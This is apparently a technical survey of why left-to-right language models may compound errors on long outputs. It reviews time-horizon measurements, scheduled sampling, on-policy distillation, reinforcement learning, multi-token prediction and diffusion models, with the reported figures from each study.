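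On this task, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after a wholly wrong history as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or check their answers did not remove the effect of earlier errors. The training may have directed the models toward getting the task right instead of continuing the pattern. A simpler explanation is that the thinking models did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, which suggests that some of the improvement came from ignoring bad prefixes, not from learning to recover from them.

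Reasoning also let models complete longer calculations in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy when it used reasoning, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A running total has one right answer at each step, and noticing a mistake later doesn't help. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. They note, however, that doing well on their sums is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks.

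### Failure rates on long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions such as running a program and reading the results. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimates this from the time skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task would take two hours for someone new to the project, not for an experienced member of the team.

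Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate halves with each additional horizon:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, each of which must succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

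The rule predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, which is further from the prediction. The human results didn't fit well either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

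In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one parameter, $k$:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k=1$ this is the constant rate, and with $k$ below 1 the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks well beyond the horizon:

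| Length of task | Constant rate ($k=1$) | Agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern. In *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, and squaring the first gives about 5%.

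A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if every mistake made the agent fail, as in the earlier example of errors that cluster in hard questions. Ord had raised this second possibility himself. METR's curves compare success on different tasks and don't follow the risk through a single task, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

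Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the bend in a curve of success against human time may come from the choice of scale.

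### What a 27-hour horizon implies

Time horizons have kept growing. METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The exact length is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62. The pace of growth is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

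Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 27-hour task and succeeds half the time. In LeCun's formula, the chance of a fatal error must then be about 7 in a million per token. At the 1% used earlier, success would be practically impossible. So either fatal errors are extremely rare or the agent repairs most of the errors it makes. The algebra of $(1-e)^n$ is correct, but it doesn't show that token-by-token generation must fail on long tasks, because $e$ can be tiny and can keep falling. Sinha and colleagues point out that when accuracy per step is already high, improvements too small to notice on a short test can double the length of task a model completes.

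With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes, but with $k=0.6$ it would be that reliable only on tasks of under a minute and a half. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain.

These agents still write one token at a time, so their success counts against the claim that generating text this way must fail on long outputs. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because the agents were also trained on their own output through reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this training, which is harder to apply when answers can't be checked automatically. In the same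 round of tests, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

An agent's prefix also contains text it didn't write. When it runs a program and gets an error message, the message adds accurate information about its mistake to the prefix. A base model continuing a story never gets this feedback. A model that recovers from mistakes with such feedback might drift badly without it. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from training on a model's own output would require training two copies of the same base model, one on its own output and the other on human text only, and giving both the same prefixes.

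## Trials of training on the model's own outputs

If a model writes badly because it trained only on human prefixes, training it on its own prefixes should help. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2015. The results are hard to interpret because most of the methods also change something else, such as the target the model learns from. An improvement may therefore have another cause, and a method may fail only because it was badly designed.

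### Scheduled sampling

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) randomly chose which previous token to give the model before each prediction. With probability $\epsilon$ they used the true token, and otherwise they used one sampled from the model's own probabilities. They started with a high $\epsilon$ and lowered it during training, because a model's outputs are gibberish early in training.

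In image captioning, Bengio and colleagues raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6 by mixing the model's own words into its input during training. A model that trained only on its own words scored 11.2. Mixing in random words from the vocabulary instead gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from adding noise of any kind.

The effect was much larger in speech recognition, where a recurrent network had to label each short slice of a recording. These are the shares of slices it got wrong:

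| Training | Given the true previous label | Given its own previous label |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, $\epsilon$ from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Own labels only | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The columns come from different sets of recordings, but a jump from 15% to 46% is far too big for that to explain. Teacher forcing seriously hurt performance here. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network learned to rely on the previous label and neglected the sound, because neighbouring slices usually have the same label. This resembles the lookup shortcut in the path-star task.

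### Huszár's objection

In DAgger, the expert supplies a new label for each situation the learner gets into, whereas scheduled sampling keeps the label from the original text. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a model that has written "I took a walk" when the true text is "I took a long walk". The target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "I took a walk walk".

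Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the flaw lies in the objective, so more data can't remove it. The proof uses texts of two tokens. Suppose that a language has only two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", and each makes up half of the data. After a true "New", the target is always "York". But when the program replaces the first word with the model's own choice, that choice has nothing to do with the text the target comes from. After a sampled "New", the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. The model can't tell a true "New" from a sampled one, so it gets the lowest loss by mixing the two cases:

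$$q(x_2\mid x_1)=\epsilon\,p(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-\epsilon)\,p(x_2)$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, the model with the lowest training loss gives "York" a probability of 0.75 after "New", and a quarter of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Its loss on the second word is 0.56 nats. A model that had learned the language perfectly would have an infinite loss, because the training target after "New" is sometimes "Angeles", which that model would give zero probability. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the second word in the lowest-loss model's output becomes independent of the first.

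The speech results fit this analysis. With $\epsilon$ near zero, the network did about equally well whether it was given true labels or its own, which suggests that it had learned to ignore both. Ignoring the labels helps when the recording contains the answer, but a model that continues a story has no input except the prefix.

Huszár speculated that scheduled sampling worked for captions because training stopped before the model reached the wrong optimum. Speech networks trained with scheduled sampling did start to get worse after about nine passes over the data, compared with 14 for teacher forcing. Bengio and colleagues, however, attribute this to an approximation in their updates.

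### Discriminators and overlap scores

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) avoids the misplaced target. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second network, a discriminator, which is trained to classify from the model's internal activity whether the model is reading true text or its own output. The model is also trained to make the discriminator fail, so that it behaves the same way in both modes.

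The method made training take three times as long. On English text processed letter by letter, it lowered the loss from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and on the same text processed word by word it made no difference. The small gain is doubtful evidence about exposure bias, because the loss is measured on true prefixes, where exposure bias does no harm. Lamb and colleagues describe the method as a regularizer, meaning that it helps the model generalize from limited data. They also report that it improved samples much longer than the training sequences, as judged by people.

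Ranzato and colleagues proposed a method called MIXER, which rewards the model for the quality of the whole sentence. It first trains in the ordinary way. Then the model writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself, and a reinforcement learning rule makes those words more probable if the finished sentence scores above expectation. The model's own share grows step by step until it writes the entire sentence. Reinforcement learning from a random start never worked, because a model choosing blindly among some 10,000 words almost never writes anything worth rewarding. The scores below are BLEU for translations and captions and ROUGE, a similar overlap score, for summaries:

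| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER did best in every comparison, but a further test shows why it is risky to credit this to fixing exposure bias. On summaries, a model rewarded for ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of a model trained with teacher forcing. If training on its own outputs had improved the model's writing in general, both scores should have risen. Much of the gain therefore came from optimizing the metric used in the test.

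Other researchers trained models entirely on their own text using generative adversarial networks (GANs), which reward the model for text that a discriminator classifies as human writing. Early papers reported better sentences than ordinary training produced. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that most of these comparisons ignored diversity. On an artificial language with known probabilities, the best GAN scored 6.9 and an ordinary model scored 9.4, where lower is better. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.5, and at a temperature near zero it reached 4.6 by repeating the same sentence.

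Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of every model and compared quality at equal diversity. On news text, ordinary training did better than the GANs at every level of diversity, even though their own GAN had six times as many trial runs to find good settings. They concluded that exposure bias was less of a problem than the difficulty of training GANs. Their comparison doesn't measure the harm from exposure bias, because the problems of GAN training could hide any benefit from reducing it. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap with a GAN that was slightly better than ordinary training at keeping whole passages consistent, but worse at local consistency.

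### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually the student trains on text that the teacher or a person wrote, which is teacher forcing again. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades every token:

1. The student answers a prompt by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the finished answer in a single parallel pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
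3. Each token $y_t$ receives a reward that compares the teacher's probability $q_T$ with the student's $q_S$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far:

$$r_t=\log q_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log q_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The student then writes new answers.

Suppose the student writes "took" after "I took a". The student gave that word a probability of 0.01, and the teacher would have given it 0.0001, so the reward is ln(0.0001/0.01) ≈ −4.6. Averaged over the student's choices, the reward equals minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. The method is DAgger with a model in place of the human expert. Unlike scheduled sampling, it has a sensible target after any prefix. If the student has written "I took a walk", the teacher gives probabilities for what can follow those words,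 so the target doesn't require a second "walk".

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced a general form of the method that allows several divergences and any mixture of fixed text and student text. Its teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and its students were 4 to 38 times smaller. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual kinds of distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. On grade-school mathematics problems, students trained only on their own solutions did better than those trained on a fixed set or a mixture.

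This is better evidence for exposure bias than the earlier trials, since the teacher stays the same and only the source of the text changes. It isn't conclusive, because the student also generates new text at every step, whereas a fixed data set repeats. The students were also much too small to copy their teacher exactly, and in theory errors can compound most when the fit is poor.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) brought the method to wider attention with figures on cost. It cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, who began with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teacher-written text. AIME is an American mathematics competition:

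| Further training | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar student from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from a run of 400,000 examples, it estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The two kinds of training used different teachers and opposite directions of KL divergence, so the difference in computation does not measure exposure bias alone.

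These figures also exclude the training of the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with its teacher in about a seventh to a tenth of the updates that reinforcement learning had taken, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning had gone into finding a good strategy, and copying that strategy took much less.

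### Where a teacher's grades mislead

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that on-policy distillation is now a core technique of post-training but doesn't always work. It finds that scoring higher than the student on tests is not enough, because the teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that the student has not already met in training.

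Grading one token at a time also assigns some of the blame to the wrong tokens. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text. That is reasonable, but the usual method also never penalizes a token for the problems it causes later. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this approach myopic and shows that matching the teacher on whole answers is a reinforcement learning problem. Thinking Machines Lab found no improvement when it also counted later rewards.

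Confident mistakes are particularly hard to correct. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard update is weak for tokens the student is sure of, because it is proportional to one minus the student's probability. If the student gives a token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is −0.68, but the push on that token's score is only about −0.007. The paper's version uses the difference between the two probabilities instead.

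A large disagreement between a teacher and a student may also concern only style, as nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* about a variant in which a model acts as its own teacher. *Miles v0.1* (2026), the documentation of a training system, reports that distillation alone can more than halve the length of a student's answers without a reliable change in accuracy. An agent's history contains program output as well as its own words, so *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's grades only to the tokens the student wrote, in coding sessions that can exceed 128,000 tokens.

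### Reinforcement learning changes the goal

Reinforcement learning, too, trains a model on its own attempts, and so removes the mismatch between training and use. It usually has no teacher. A program checks the finished answer $y$ and returns a reward $R(y)$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the basic method, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

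where $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more likely. Teacher forcing has the same sum, but with human text in place of the model's own and no $R(y)$. Reinforcement learning therefore changes both the text and the goal, from matching what people wrote to earning reward.

If every answer earned a reward of 1, the average update would be zero, because a model already matches its own output. A model therefore learns nothing from its own text unless something else judges that text. In practice, training on ungraded output can even make a model worse. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers without grading them, it became worse at following instructions. Random differences between batches had changed the model slightly, so the fixed answers no longer matched what it would produce.

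When an agent improves after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to recover from its mistakes, found better strategies, or simply learned what the checker rewards. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study, attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training mainly to exploration, or trying paths that the training examples don't contain. It also proves that the basic reinforcement learning method tends to make the model's outputs less diverse, which is a drawback of giving up the goal of matching text.

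### How much information a reward carries

A reward of 1 or 0 says little about a long answer. If a share $s$ of attempts succeed and each attempt takes $N$ tokens, the reward carries at most

$$\frac{-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)}{N}$$

bits per token. The numerator is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. Ord compared this with pretraining in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, each token of human text offers about 3 bits. A reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens offers less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's task that takes a million tokens offers less than a millionth of a bit. Ord puts the overall loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026)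 adds that writing a token also costs much more computation than reading one.

Ord says these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The bits also differ in value. Most of the 3 bits may be irreducible entropy, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose, while a reward always concerns success at the task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show that a few relevant bits can substantially raise a model's accuracy. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training has to store irrelevant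 details of each solution because nothing marks them as irrelevant. The pretraining data may have included similar problems, so the 26 bytes probably brought out an ability the model already had.

The saving in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment was 50 to 100 times, which is also smaller than a count of bits would suggest. A teacher grades every token, so for answers thousands of tokens long, its grades should carry thousands of times more information than a single reward.

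In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that an improvement as large as a new GPT generation would require about a million times more reinforcement learning, and relates this to the shortage of information. The connection is weak, because a constant shortage would multiply the training needed for every improvement by the same factor without making returns diminish faster. Ord more plausibly suggests that models gain deep but narrow skills from reinforcement learning, whereas they learn something about every subject from pretraining. This would also explain how small amounts of information can greatly improve performance on chosen tasks while the base model's pretraining loss stays the same.

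### Why pretraining stays teacher-forced

One drawback of scheduled sampling is that it can slow training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the ordinary method is inherently sequential, because each sampled token depends on the ones before it. Bengio and colleagues found that it hardly slowed training, but they used recurrent networks, which process tokens in order anyway. A transformer would lose the advantage of parallel training.

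Human text also supplies a target for every token from the start of training, when the model's own outputs are useless. Ranzato and colleagues needed ordinary next-token training before rewards could work at all, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* likewise assumes a student that already writes adequately. Reverse KL is also limited at this stage because it mostly selects among outputs the student might already produce. Thinking Machines Lab used ordinary training to give a model knowledge of the company's internal documents, then used on-policy distillation to restore the instruction-following that this training had damaged.

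Teacher forcing also has a sound objective, unlike scheduled sampling. On-policy distillation can at best reproduce the teacher's probabilities, and a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher to distill from.

Some smaller models have begun to train on their own outputs before post-training. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. The student model continues the beginning of an ordinary document for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher model scores the student's 16 most likely next tokens at each step. No one has to write prompts or check answers, so the method can use the same kind of text as pretraining, but it still requires a student that can already generate coherent text and a teacher to score it.

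## Trials of predicting more than the next token

Researchers can keep human text as the prefix and change what the model has to predict from it. The target might be several tokens, a summary of the rest of the text, or missing words in the middle of a sentence. These targets don't directly address exposure bias, because the model still gets no practice at continuing its own mistakes. They are mainly meant to make shortcuts less useful. One such shortcut is the lookup in the path-star task, which works only because the model can see the true previous token.

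### Several tokens from one position

In multi-token prediction, a shared network processes the text, and $n$ separate output heads predict the next $n$ tokens from the same position. After "I took a", one head has to predict "long" and another has to predict "walk" without seeing "long". The loss adds up all the predictions:

$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, argue that predicting several tokens at once gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. Suppose the hero of a story could go to Paris or Rome, and the words that follow depend on the choice. Before the city appears, those later words are as hard to predict as the city itself. With four heads, ten terms of the loss depend on the choice of city, compared with four for an ordinary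 token. With $n$ heads, the counts are $n(n+1)/2$ and $n$.

They trained models of six sizes on code, removing a layer from the shared network for every head they added so that the sizes stayed equal. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises:

| Parameters | Next token only | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 |
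| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 |

Predicting extra tokens hurt the two smallest models and helped the rest. The paper's main result, 17% more problems solved, is a relative gain and amounts to 4.5 percentage points for the largest model. In a separate test of models with 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens worked better on MBPP than predicting two, six or eight. But the four-token lead over next-token training shrank from 3.8 to 2.4 points when the models trained longer, for four passes over the data.

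The gain was much larger for a model that read single bytes. Predicting eight bytes instead of one raised its MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. Much of next-byte prediction is only spelling, but eight bytes of this training data make up about three tokens, so predicting eight brings the task closer to ordinary token prediction.

The results were weaker on ordinary language. Multiple-choice scores stayed level when models were trained to predict two tokens and fell slightly with four, while summaries improved a little. In grade-school mathematics, the two-token model scored higher than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but lower after 500 billion. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra targets help a model learn certain skills sooner but hinder it once it has learned them.

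They also suggest that multi-token prediction narrows the mismatch between training and generation, though it does so only in a limited sense. The later heads predict without seeing the true tokens in between, as a model does when it generates, but every prefix is still human text.

### Faster generation

The extra heads can also speed up generation through speculative decoding. They predict the next few tokens, and the model then checks all the predictions in one parallel pass. It keeps those that come before the first mismatch with the next-token head's prediction, so the text is the same as it would have been without the extra heads. With four heads, Gloeckle and colleagues generated code 3 times faster and ordinary text 2.7 times faster.

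DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a sequential variant, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An extra module predicts the second token ahead from the main model's internal state and the true first token, and further modules can predict later tokens in the same way. Each module therefore still relies on teacher forcing, but the main model's state has to be useful for both predictions. The stated purpose is to improve the main model, and developers can discard the modules after training.

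The gain in speed is better documented than the gain in quality. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model accepts 80–90% of the guesses for the second token, which makes generation 1.8 times faster. This is about the speedup to expect when each pass yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens. On quality, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's comparison of models with and without the modules leaves out the extra training time. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), other Chinese developers have built the design into MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, which the gain in speed alone could justify.

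### Summaries of the future

A few extra heads can't reach an event 100 tokens away. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, used a single extra head that predicts a summary of the later text. They tried two kinds:

- a list of which tokens appear in a window of later text, in any order;
- the internal state of a second model that reads the text from right to left.

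On path-star graphs with two arms, the list was enough for perfect accuracy, while next-token training and ordinary multi-token prediction both failed. The list is less useful when much of the later text is unrelated to the current passage. On a version of the family-tree task that strung several unrelated families together, the list stopped speeding up learning once there were more than six families. The learned summary helped at every number of families tested, since the right-to-left model keeps mainly what is useful for predicting the next token.

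They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Both multi-token methods in this comparison used one extra head. The scores are percentages, and for mathematics and code they count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded:

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | DeepSeek's variant | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
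| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The learned summary did best or tied for best on five of the six tests, but its lead on MATH is within the margin of error. The ranking also depends on model size. DeepSeek's variant scored highest on both ARC tests with 3 billion parameters but lowest with 8 billion. The reported margins of error on ARC are close to zero, which suggests that they come from testing one model repeatedly rather than training several, so some of these differences may be luck.

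Training the right-to-left model also roughly doubles the computation. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same data but did not account for the extra computation in their comparison, arguing that data is now scarcer than computation. A company deciding how to spend a fixed budget would want to know what next-token training achieves with twice the computation.

### Forward, backward and internal predictions

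*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two networks, one that reads a prefix from left to right and another that reads a later part of the text from right to left. Using both networks, the model predicts the token just after the prefix and the token just before the later part. A text of 256 tokens provides about 33,000 pairs of prefix and later part to train on. To generate text, the model leaves the later part empty and writes from left to right as usual.

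A belief state is a summary of the prefix that contains everything useful for predicting the rest. Hu and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exactly right, the forward network's output is a belief state. Perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so no single output has to contain all the useful information.

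Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on path-star graphs with two arms of 5 nodes, five arms of 5 and two arms of 20, and it solved all three types. Ordinary training did no better than picking an arm at random, and teacherless training solved only the smallest type. When they removed either the backward network or the backward prediction from the Belief State Transformer, accuracy fell to chance.

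This success depended partly on plentiful data. Hu and colleagues generated new graphs throughout training and used only 50 node numbers, as Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. With the original 200,000 examples and 100 node numbers, the Belief State Transformer began to fail on graphs with seven arms of seven nodes.

Teoh and colleagues' own method solved nearly all of these graphs. It adds a small network that takes the transformer's internal state $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the next internal state:

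$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,\,x_{t+1})$$

Training brings $\hat h_{t+1}$ and $h_{t+1}$ closer together while also minimizing the usual next-token loss. If the next-token and next-state predictions were both perfect, one could generate the entire continuation from $h_t$ alone by alternating between them, so $h_t$ would be a belief state. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target, the method raised accuracy from 33% to 55% when it predicted one state ahead, and to 59% when it predicted eight. Multi-token prediction eight steps ahead reached 57%, so most of the improvement doesn't require predicting internal states.

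The gain nearly disappeared on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, leaving out the Belief State Transformer because it required too much compute. Predicting two internal states ahead raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but perplexity on held-out web text worsened from 10.52 to 10.88, an increase in loss of about 0.03 nats per token. The clearest practical benefit is again speed, since the same model generated text up to 3.3 times faster.

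### Filling in hidden words

Masked diffusion models give up the left-to-right order altogether. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters by Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trains as follows:

1. The program picks a share $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token of a human text with probability $t$, replacing it with a blank.
3. The model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the program calculates the loss on those tokens only, divided by $t$.

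On average this loss is never lower than the true loss on the whole text, so reducing it is a sound way to fit the distribution. The model doesn't need a causal mask because it can't copy a token that the program has removed from the input. If the program hides "took" and "long" in "I took a long walk", the model can use "walk" to predict both.

To generate text, the model starts with only blanks and predicts every token. The program keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest and repeats.

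Since this training favours neither direction, it ought to avoid the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues gave models one line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next line or the previous one, using 496 pairs of lines:

| Line requested | LLaDA 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 48.8% | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| Previous | 42.4% | 38.0% | 34.3% |

LLaDA was nearly as good backwards as forwards, which supports the view that the reversal curse comes from the training objective. But its lead in recalling previous lines is modest, and the gap between directions is small mainly because its forward recall is poor. The models also trained on different data, with LLaDA using 2.3 trillion tokens and the Qwen2.5 base model 18 trillion.

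Masked diffusion has its own gap between training and generation. In training, the visible tokens come from human text. In generation, they come from the model itself, and a wrong token that the program keeps can cause errors in later predictions. The program also hides tokens at random in training but reveals the most probable ones first in generation.

Filling in several blanks at once can also produce words that don't belong together. In the language whose only texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", a perfect model that faces two blanks gives each first word and each second word a probability of one half. If the program samples both words independently in the same step, half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling in one word per step avoids this but loses the gain in speed.

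### Repeated data

Diffusion models seem to have an advantage over next-token models when training data is limited. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two over repeated passes through a limited data set. Next-token models did better at first but then began to memorize the data, and with enough computation the diffusion models overtook them. This is probably because diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same text gives the model a new prediction task.

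*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the advantage to this random hiding, not to diffusion itself. Next-token models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network or input, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Developers who are short of data may just need to add more noise to ordinary training. When Mahajan and colleagues trained models on the same 50 billion tokens 20 times, all the methods with extra targets beat plain next-token training on average, including DeepSeek's variant, which had done worse than plain training on fresh data.

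### Systems released in 2026

The strongest evidence that diffusion can match left-to-right training comes from iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA trained on 12 trillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, the base model averages 63.9 points on eight tests, compared with 63.3 for the Qwen2.5 base model of similar size. After post-training, iLLaDA trails 67.1 to 77.1. Its developers attribute this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 received. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of 2026.

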